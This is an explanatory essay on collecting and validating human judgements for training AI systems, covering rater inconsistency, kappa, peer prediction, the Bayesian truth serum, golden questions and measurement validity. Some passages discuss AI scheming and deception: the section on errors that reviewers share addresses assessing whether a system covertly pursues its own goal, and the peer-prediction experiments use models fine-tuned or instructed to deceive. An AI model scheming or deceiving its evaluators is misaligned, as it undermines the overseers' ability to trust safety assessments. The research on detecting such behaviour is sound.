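| Form | Example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two essays is better? | How much better, whether either is any good, and why |
| Rating | How good is this essay, from 0 to 100? | What the number combines, and whether two raters mean the same by 70 |
| Written critique | What are the essay's main strengths and faults? | Easy comparison, and whatever the critic can't put into words |
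| Forecast | How likely is it that most of a panel will find an invalid step? | The rater's own opinion, and any quality that no later event reveals |

Pairwise choices are quick and don't require raters to share a scale, which helps explain why reward models are usually trained on them. But a rater who thinks both essays are worthless still has to pick one, and that pick looks like any other preference in the data. Forecasts are the only one of the four kinds of judgement that the laboratory can check later, so it can pay for them by Brier score.

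The laboratory can't assume that different ways of asking for a judgement will give the same result. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of behavioural research on this problem. Psychologists found in 1971 that people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change the spread of answers, because many people would otherwise invent an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

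Raters may also interpret a vague word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking separate questions about specific qualities. It is therefore better to ask "Does the essay contain a step that doesn't follow?" than "Is the essay well argued?", although the first question covers less.

### What to store

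A judgement recorded only as "yes" or 70 is almost useless to someone who finds it three years later. The invented example below shows a fuller *judgement record* for one of the laboratory's essays.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Essay | No. 117, which argues for a regulated market in kidneys |
| Rater | No. 14, lecturer in medical ethics for nine years, has published against organ markets |
| What the rater saw | The whole essay (1,020 words), without its source or anyone else's opinion, as the second of three that day |
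| Exact question | "Does the essay contain a step that doesn't follow from what comes before it?" |
| Options | Yes, no, no opinion |
| Answer | Yes |
| Confidence | 80% sure of giving the same answer after a second careful reading |
| Reason | Paragraph 4 goes from "sellers consent" to "sellers are not exploited" without an argument |
| Prediction | 25% of the other raters will say yes |
| Time and help | 14 minutes, no AI assistance declared |
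| Repeat | Read again after 12 days among other essays: yes, 75% sure |

Recording the rater's published views lets someone check later whether opponents of organ markets find more faults in essays that defend them. The confidence entry refers to a definite event because "80% sure" means little unless the rater knows what she is 80% sure of. "No opinion" needs its own option because a rater with no view and a rater who finds an essay middling might both answer 50 on a scale. The reason lets another reader look at paragraph 4 and disagree. The prediction about other raters takes a few seconds to make, and one of the payment methods below requires it.

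### Answers with no opinion behind them

The repeat reading matters because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. In a famous study from 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions at different times gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when people rate the outputs of language models. They place answers on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a rater's values:

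- A *non-attitude* reveals nothing, because the rater has no preference and answers only to complete the task.
- A *constructed preference* reveals a little. The rater puts it together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A *genuine preference* reveals the most, though it may still be unsettled.

They add *measurement artifacts*, which come from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater who misread the task.

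To help separate these, a researcher can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks can detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something unintended. Researchers have to interview raters or compare how different groups answer to find that out.

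Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with AI models, they found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers interpreted 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each type is among ratings in general.

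PluriHarms, the second collection, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters as a group also scored the reworded version 15 points lower, so some may have seen a real difference between the two.

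The broader figures on inconsistency may overstate it. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of those 136 involved identical AI answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more.

The paper's best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. The second figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The source of the 18.6% is unclear. In simulations with panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the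 inconsistent half. The 18.6% could be those 17 prompts out of about 91, or all 28 out of about 150. If the total was 150, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts (17 of 150).

The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. A careful rater who distinguishes mild prompts from serious ones within a theme can therefore look inconsistent. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that filtering is neutral, because removing "inconsistent" raters in this collection meant removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter produces a better reward model.

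Repeating questions is safer, and it can be cheap. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also want 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but an ethicist who reads 40 essays would see only two of them again at a 5% rate. The laboratory could pool the repeats of ten such readers to estimate how stable the panel's ratings are, but two repeats each would be too few to decide which readers to trust.

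### How far raters agree

Repeats compare a rater with herself. To compare her with someone else, researchers usually correct for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two raters:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own proportion of yes answers but assigned them at random. Suppose two ethicists read 40 essays and say whether each contains an invalid step.

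| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 6 | 6 |
| A says no | 4 | 24 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 essays, so pₒ is 0.75. A says yes to 30% of the essays and B to 25%, which gives

pₑ = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60

and κ = 0.15 / 0.40 ≈ 0.38. Although they agree on three quarters of the essays, they have covered less than two fifths of the distance between luck and perfect agreement. With only 40 essays, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, handles larger panels, missing answers and numerical scales.

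Kappa depends on how common the flaws are as well as how well the raters read. If both raters had passed the same 30 essays and each had found a flaw in 5 that the other passed, they would still agree on 75% of the essays, but κ would be −0.14. Comparing kappas from different collections of essays can therefore be misleading.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish carelessness from a real dispute. If rater A requires every premise to have a defence and rater B doesn't, each may be perfectly consistent, and training them to agree would raise kappa by suppressing one of the two standards. Even when kappa is high, raters can be wrong about quality.

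### Paying for honesty without an answer key

A flat fee gives raters no reason to lie, but no reason to read carefully either. A bonus for giving the same answer as another rater is the obvious remedy, but it can penalize the most careful readers for answering honestly. For example, if any flaw in an essay would be easy to miss, a reader who finds none might expect 90% of other readers to find none. A reader who finds one takes that as evidence that the flaw is there, but might still expect 60% of the others to miss it. She then has a 60% chance of the bonus if she answers "no flaw" and only 40% if she tells the truth.

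*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed *peer prediction*, which avoids this by paying raters for how well their answers predict someone else's. The laboratory converts each answer into a forecast and scores it against another rater's answer. Here, an answer of "no flaw" becomes a 0.9 probability that the other rater will say "no flaw", and an answer of "flaw" becomes a 0.6 probability that the other rater will say "no flaw". Under the Brier score, a rater who found a flaw expects 0.76 if she reports it and 0.67 if she hides it. A rater who found none expects 0.91 if she says so and 0.82 if she lies. Both do best by being honest, as long as they expect the other rater to be honest too.

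The catch is that the laboratory has to know the 90% and the 60% in advance, and the raters have to share those beliefs.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method that doesn't need the payer to know those numbers, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who gives answer k earns

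score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of raters who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), yⱼ is the rater's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive constant. The first term, the *information score*, is high for answers that turn out more common than people predicted. The second, the *prediction score*, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

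Suppose 40% of a panel answer yes when asked whether an essay contains an invalid step, but on average the panel predicted that 25% would. Everyone who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47. If the average prediction for no was 75%, those who said no get ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22, a lower score even though they were the majority.

The method works because people use their own opinion as evidence of what others think. The reader who found the subtle flaw expects 40% of readers to find it. She expects those readers to predict 40%, as she does, and the rest to predict 10%. The geometric mean of those predictions is about 17%, so she expects "flaw" to earn ln(0.40/0.17), or about 0.8, and "no flaw" to earn about −0.2. The reader who found no flaw expects to earn about 0.04 for answering "no flaw" truthfully and −0.14 for falsely answering "flaw".

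Prelec's proof assumes many raters who start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they noticed, which isn't true of philosophers who have argued about organ markets for years. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves for a related method that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if the pool is large enough and every member comes from the same varied population. A panel of a dozen ethicists probably isn't large enough. Small panels also make the logarithms unstable, and a single prediction of 0% breaks the formula, so the laboratory would have to set a minimum such as 1%.

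MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Researchers have proposed many other methods since 2004, and a review by Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. Most raters won't work through the logarithms in the truth serum's scoring formula, so they have to trust the laboratory when it tells them that honest answers earn more.

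### Collusion, empty answers and shared bias

Under these methods, honesty is a good strategy for a rater when the others are honest, but other strategies can also be stable. If every rater in the peer-prediction example always says "no flaw" without reading, each earns 0.99, while honest raters average 0.89. A rater who alone reads the output and reports a flaw gets 0.84, so nobody has a reason to switch. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*.

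The truth serum handles it better. If everyone says "no flaw" and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero. But raters can also collude through their predictions. If they all say yes while predicting that only 10% will, each gets an information score of 2.3 and a prediction score of −2.3α, so they gain whenever α is below 1. With α equal to 1, the scores of the whole panel always add up to zero, so the panel can't gain as a group, whether its members collude or answer honestly.

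Qiu and colleagues use a payment that the economists' literature on peer prediction had already developed, which subtracts whatever a predictor expected anyway:

payment = ln P(other's answer | this answer) − ln P(other's answer)

If everyone always says "no flaw" and the predictor accounts for this, both probabilities are 1 and the payment is zero. If the predictor still predicts honest answers, always saying "no flaw" earns 0.049 per essay in the running example, compared with an average of 0.035 for honest reading.

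Payments of this kind cannot distinguish a shared insight from a shared bias. Suppose half the essays are long, and two raters who read for depth each call half of the essays deep and agree 75% of the time. They earn 0.13 on average. If both instead call every long essay deep and no others, they always agree and earn ln 2 ≈ 0.69, more than five times as much. Two hurried readers could arrive at this shortcut separately, without conspiring.

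The easiest shortcut for raters today is to paste the essay into a chatbot. Raters who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other even if they haven't read the essay. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to score workers' answers conditional on outside information, such as a language model's answers, so agreement that the chatbot already explains should earn little. The laboratory could also condition on essay length, but it can correct only for shortcuts it has thought of, and a rater who honestly shares the chatbot's opinion also loses credit.

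Paying for effort may also be unfair. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), which proposes another such method, warns that these incentives can disadvantage people with little time, few resources or less familiarity with the task. On an ethics panel, this could reduce the range of opinions the laboratory hears.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues replaced the human raters with language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The expert doesn't have to judge whether either answer is right. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the second participant earns ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92.

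In the main experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge's scores. The 37,079 questions covered 85 fields and had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

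Weak experts often did better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot and a lying one does visible harm. In a separate test, the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge that rated the answers directly reached 0.24, so peer prediction is mainly useful when no judge that strong is available or trustworthy.

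In the training experiment, four copies of one model supplied the answers, and only one copy was instructed to deceive. In a test with a different expert, Mistral-7B, deceivers earned more than honest participants once they made up at least half the group, which is the failure that theory predicts. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still earned more when the two groups were equal, but results were mixed when deceivers outnumbered them three to one.

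The breakdown by subject is discouraging for the kidney essays. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' starting beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. Even the humanities questions had right answers, unlike the kidney question.

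### A contract for raters

The laboratory could also base raters' pay on planted items with known answers, as Huang and colleagues did with their specialists. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model this as a principal–agent problem in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. A company pays each rater a base wage and adds a bonus if the rater does well enough on n of these items, called *golden questions*. In one version, the rater chooses a commitment level θ, answers properly with probability θ, and otherwise tosses a coin.

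Golden questions need clear answers. If 95% of attentive readers prefer the same one of two outputs, a fully committed rater picks it 95% of the time, and a rater with θ = 0.6 picks it 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. If attentive readers split evenly, both raters pick it half the time, so the question can't distinguish them. Golden questions also have to look like the other questions, or raters will save their effort for them.

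Making the test longer removes luck from the bonus only slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract that still secures the effort the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 golden questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. The variance would shrink exponentially if a rater's effort never changed, but a rater who is almost certain to pass relaxes until passing is uncertain again. Because raters dislike risk, the company has to compensate them for the luck that remains. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

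To find golden questions cheaply, they used a reward model to pick the pairs on which it was most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They then tested 90 raters on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants. Some raters got these disguised golden questions, while others got questions that openly told them which option to select. Raters who answered every golden question correctly did better on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider for the disguised questions. The comparison supports using golden questions to identify careful raters, but it is weaker evidence of how much a bonus makes raters more careful.

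A reward model would be a poor source of golden questions about kidney essays, because a rater with better taste than the model could fail them. Raters may also recognise clear cases even when their format is ordinary. They could then read those cases properly and guess on the difficult ones, where the laboratory most wants their opinions.

The laboratory could therefore pay its ethicists a flat fee that covers the time a careful reading takes, even if they answer "no opinion". It could add a bonus for catching planted flaws without rejecting sound passages, and a small one for accurately predicting the panel's answers, since it can check those predictions against the actual shares. Opinions on an essay's overall merit would earn no bonus. The truth serum may be worth a trial on narrow questions if the laboratory can recruit a large panel. Ten ethicists who know one another's published views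 are too few, and could probably guess what the others will say without reading the essay.

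## When a human judgement counts as a measurement

Suppose one of the laboratory's ethicists gives a kidney essay 7 out of 10. "This rater gave the essay 7" is a fact, which anyone can confirm from the judgement record. "The essay's quality is 7" is a further claim, and the record alone can't support it. It is easy to slide from one to the other through a series of claims that sound alike:

| Claim | What would support it |
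|---|---|
| This rater gave the essay 7 | The record |
| This rater would give it about 7 again | Repeat readings |
| Ethicists like these would give it 7 on average | More raters, chosen to represent the group |
| The essay's quality is 7 | Evidence that the marks track quality |

Repeat readings and larger panels show how people respond to the essay, and a panel's average mark can measure the panel's opinion very well. But more marks of the same kind won't show whether that opinion is a valid guide to the essay's quality.

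### From an idea to a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply their methods to AI. They distinguish four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word such as "quality".
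- The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition of one of those meanings. It states which observable things count and how they combine.
- The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as instructions for raters and a rule for adding up their answers.
- The *measurements* are the numbers for particular outputs.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, a researcher might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The quantity to measure is the number of times these patterns occur. The researcher chooses an instrument only after these steps, for instance by deciding whether linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers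 should count the patterns.

When the laboratory asks for an overall mark out of 10, it has a background concept (a good essay), an instrument (the question, the scale and the panel) and a measurement (7). It has no systematized concept, so each rater has to supply their own. Wallach and colleagues find the same gap in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. The crowdworkers who helped build them had only a broad definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

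The laboratory could create a measure for one aspect of quality, such as how well an essay deals with objections. Ethicists on both sides could agree on the eight main objections to each position. An essay would earn one point for each objection it states in a form the objectors would accept, and another for each one it answers with a reason. An essay that states five fairly and answers three would score 8 out of 16.

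An ethicist might argue that one brilliant answer to the strongest objection is worth more than three routine answers. This dispute is useful, and she can raise it without knowing anything about machine learning. A single mark out of 10 would have hidden it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for such definitions, a list of patterns with slots to fill, and a worksheet for checking them. For the essays, a pattern might be "the essay (answers, dismisses or ignores) (objection)". A format like this makes a definition explicit, but people still have to decide whether it defines the right thing.

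### Why agreement is not enough

Assume for the moment that an essay has a true quality of 6, and that 100 raters mark it. A confident tone impresses all of them, which adds a shared bias of 1 point to every mark. Each mark also contains individual error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average will be close to 7, with a standard error of

1.5 / √100 = 0.15

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.7 to 7.3, so the result looks precise, but it is a precise estimate of the wrong number. Adding raters reduces only the individual error. The typical total error, which is √(bias² + standard error²), never falls below 1:

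| Raters | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1.00 |

A bias that adds 1 point to every essay's mark leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that raises some marks more than others can distort the ranking and also make the raters look more reliable. Suppose the true quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 1, and each rater's independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation between two raters' marks is then 0.31. Now suppose all raters also respond to the essays' tone, which is unrelated to quality, and this adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two raters rises to 0.47, but the correlation between one rater's marks and true quality falls from 0.55 to 0.49. For the average mark of 100 raters, the correlation with true quality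 falls from 0.99 to 0.70.

The judgements have become more reliable but less valid. Agreement statistics such as kappa can't show the loss of validity, because they measure only how much raters agree with one another.

### Errors that reviewers share

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that shared errors could have very serious consequences in alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of this research, and each generation helps to establish whether the next is safe. The plan would produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research don't sabotage it.

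Their argument begins with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a more powerful system in use. If people train an AI system on their own judgements on these tasks, it will learn their mistakes, including those that reviewers tend to miss. The system may also make errors unlike any that a human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Later, the research may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

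Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, combining them can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the risk of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then

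0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

which is about 50 times higher.

Such correlations have three sources. AI researchers may share parameters and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share assumptions and methods. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. Researchers also cannot safely wait until a system is in use for its behaviour to reveal a mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

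This is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental result. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. But the argument gives the laboratory a reason to ask what its reviewers have in common, because ten reviewers from the same research group may all underrate the same kind of proposal. Reviewers with different training would help to the extent that their biases differ.

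### What doctors do when there are no trials

People who write medical guidelines often have to advise doctors on questions that no good study has addressed. For decades, many of them treated expert opinion as the weakest kind of evidence. A Canadian task force put it at the bottom of its hierarchy in 1979, and some hierarchies still rank it there. GRADE, now the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, treats opinion as an interpretation of evidence rather than as evidence itself.

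Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, illustrate the difference with a surgeon. The surgeon's report of operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is *expert evidence*. The surgeon's claim that the operation is effective is an *expert opinion*. Other people can examine the evidence and notice, for instance, that the surgeon hasn't said how many of those patients would have survived without an operation, but they can't do much with the opinion except decide whether to trust it.

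They therefore recommend asking experts what they have observed, on a structured form, before the panel meets. For a guideline on a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, they asked specialists how many patients they had seen and how well various treatments had worked. They combined the answers and, as they would with a published case series, rated them as very low-certainty evidence. *GRADE notes* (Mustafa, Cuello Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar survey used for a guideline on blood clots in children, where 12 of the 26 priority questions had little or no usable evidence.

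The laboratory can ask its reviewers for the same thing. A reviewer who writes "I have run five experiments of this kind, and three failed because the test questions had leaked into the training data" is giving evidence, whereas "This proposal deserves a 4" is an opinion. The reviewer may still remember failures better than successes. Likewise, the ethicist who identified a faulty inference in paragraph 4 of an essay gave other readers a specific claim to check.

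Many guidelines leave this distinction unclear. Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues (2017), in *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*, examined 2,390 recommendations and found that 907 were labelled "expert opinion", 91% of them without a reason for the label. Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *The Semmelweis Framework*, propose clearer labels based on whether a recommendation depends on direct comparisons of treatments, indirect comparisons, studies without a comparison group, or expert judgement alone. In the last case the panel must write "consider" instead of "recommend" and add "based on expert judgement". They treat consensus as agreement among the panel, not as a kind of evidence. They developed the scheme on 30 published recommendations but haven't yet measured how consistently different people apply it.

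Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, object to dividing guidelines into evidence-based and consensus-based ones, because both need consensus. Trials may show that chemotherapy extends life slightly and has unpleasant side effects, but they can't show whether the extra time is worth the side effects. The objection to the labels is fair, but it doesn't make consensus a substitute for trials. Even after measuring the effects, a panel has to judge their value, and Schünemann and colleagues consider patients an important source for that judgement because they know what it is like to live with the treatment.

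### Testing the experts

In medicine, people try to find the observations that support an expert's opinion. In 1988, Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a method that instead tests whether the expert's judgements deserve trust. Researchers have used it for judgements about volcanic eruptions, rising sea levels and invasive species.

In the method that Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer the questions of real interest and also a set of *calibration questions* from their field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study that used the method, the ideal calibration question is one that nobody can answer yet but whose answer will later become known. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value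 90% of the time.

Each expert then receives two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance. In a simplified version that uses only the ranges, an expert should expect one of ten true values to fall outside them. The score is 0.07 if three fall outside, 0.01 if four do, and 0.002 if five do. The *information* score is higher for narrower ranges, because a range that covers every possibility is accurate but useless.

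An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores, and is zero if accuracy falls below a cut-off. Suppose one reviewer has an accuracy of 0.5 and an information score of 1.2, while another, who gave narrower ranges, has an accuracy of 0.01 and an information score of 3. The products are 0.6 and 0.03, so if both accuracies are above the cut-off, the first reviewer gets 95% of the weight.

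Testing experts is worthwhile because credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their scores also produced more accurate and more informative estimates than weighting them equally.

It is harder to establish how much better the weighted estimates are. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of an earlier set of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scores and the same questions that had set the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues ran a fairer test on 62 studies, setting the weights on some calibration questions and checking the results on the others. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first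 century sea-level rise”*, written by researchers who use the method, cites this test in support of the method.

Another weakness is the small number of calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibrations would take 1,546 judgements, whereas a typical expert might answer ten or twenty questions.

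Those questions may also provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the accuracy score assumes the questions are independent, although they often share a cause, the same problem as with the ten safety papers. If ten questions concern oil prices in different regions and a war unexpectedly disrupts the market, a good expert can miss all ten. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

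The laboratory could use the method for its research proposals by asking reviewers to forecast measurable results of pilot studies, such as how many percentage points a new training method will add to a test score. The pilots should differ, since ten studies of one model could all fail for the same reason. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the method to panels of language models and found that it could identify unreliable members, so the laboratory could test model reviewers in the same way.

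The method only works for questions that have answers. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement is unnecessary for things people can observe, such as the speed of light, and inappropriate where a field has no relevant measurements, as with questions about the behaviour of a god. A suitable question is how poisonous a new substance is to humans, which someone could measure in theory but not in practice. Ethicists and economists could forecast how a legal kidney market would change the number of transplants, but accurate forecasts wouldn't show that they are good judges of whether such a market is right.

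### When the judgement is the thing wanted

So far, the judgement has stood for something else, such as the soundness of an argument or the value of an experiment. Sometimes people's response is itself the quality being measured. If a developer wants to know whether readers enjoy a story, that quality is their enjoyment, which is different from whether they ought to enjoy it. If a confident tone makes every reader enjoy the story more, the higher ratings aren't biased. The same applies to user satisfaction and to much of what people mean by taste.

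The laboratory would still have to ask the right people and check that their answers reflect attitudes they actually hold. It would also have to specify which response it wants to measure. A reader may enjoy a story when she finishes it but feel differently a month later, and a user who is delighted by flattery today may regret having listened to it. Once the laboratory has settled these details, an average rating can be a measurement in the full sense.

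Skilled work is a harder case, because an expert's approval may be the best available guide to its quality without being the whole of it. OpenAI's GDPval, a test from 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The raters don't need a common scale, and hiding the source prevents prejudice for or against AI from deciding the result. A client would also have to rely on a professional's judgement, since nobody can wait to see how every brief turns out in court.

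Blind comparison by experts is usually better than an automatic score that nobody has validated, even though experts make mistakes. But its result supports only the claim that the experts preferred one piece of work to another. An error that none of them has time to find will not affect the comparison, and neat formatting may sway them all in the same direction. The laboratory could run a similar test on its kidney essays. An ethicist would know better than anyone whether an essay persuaded her, but she could be wrong about whether it should have.

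### The evidence that would justify the word

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The table applies them to the marks that reviewers give research proposals.

| Kind of validity | What the laboratory would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition of quality and the reviewers' questions look reasonable? |
| Content | Does the definition cover what matters most in a proposal, and do the questions match it? |
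| Convergent | Do the marks agree with a measure of similar qualities that has already passed such tests? |
| Discriminant | Do the marks differ from measures of other things, such as length or fluent writing? |
| Predictive | Do proposals with higher marks produce better results in pilot studies? |
| Hypothesis | Do the marks confirm what researchers already know, such as that removing a necessary control group makes a proposal worse? |
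| Consequential | What happens when people use the marks? Do unusual ideas disappear, for instance? |

These kinds of evidence aren't equally strong. A definition can look reasonable and still be wrong, and agreement with a second panel proves little if that panel shares the first one's biases. Checks that don't depend on another opinion, such as pilot results and planted flaws, are the most convincing.

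The laboratory can also test by experiment for a particular shared bias, provided somebody has thought of it. It could prepare two versions of an essay that make the same argument, one in a confident tone and one in a hesitant tone, and give each version to 50 raters. With individual errors of 1.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.3. A bias of 1 point would be easy to see in that difference, although it would not show in the marks for either version alone.

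Wallach and colleagues say that there is no definitive standard for how much evidence is enough, but that the standard should be higher when more depends on the result. They also stress that an instrument is valid only for a particular use and not permanently, so the laboratory would have to repeat the checks as its model changes.

Reviewers' marks for research proposals could meet this standard, because pilot studies can prove them wrong. For the kidney essays, a count of invalid steps could also meet it, if raters find the errors planted in the essays, accept sound reasoning, and do equally well whichever conclusion the essay defends. There is no comparable test for an overall mark for merit, so the laboratory should report it as a guideline panel would report advice that no studies support. The report should say that twelve ethicists gave the essay marks between 3 and 9, with an average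 of 7, based on expert judgement.

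## Using judgements in training without turning them into scores

The laboratory now has a file of opinions about its kidney essays. It can't call most of these opinions measurements, but it can still use them. The risk depends on how strongly training favours outputs that please the reader who gave the opinion. Recording an opinion does no harm even if the reader has a blind spot, but a model rewarded for pleasing that reader may learn to exploit it. In order of increasing pressure to please the reader, the laboratory can keep the opinions as records, use them to decide what to measure next, let them block a release, give them to the model as written criticism, or train a model to predict them.

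### Records and clues

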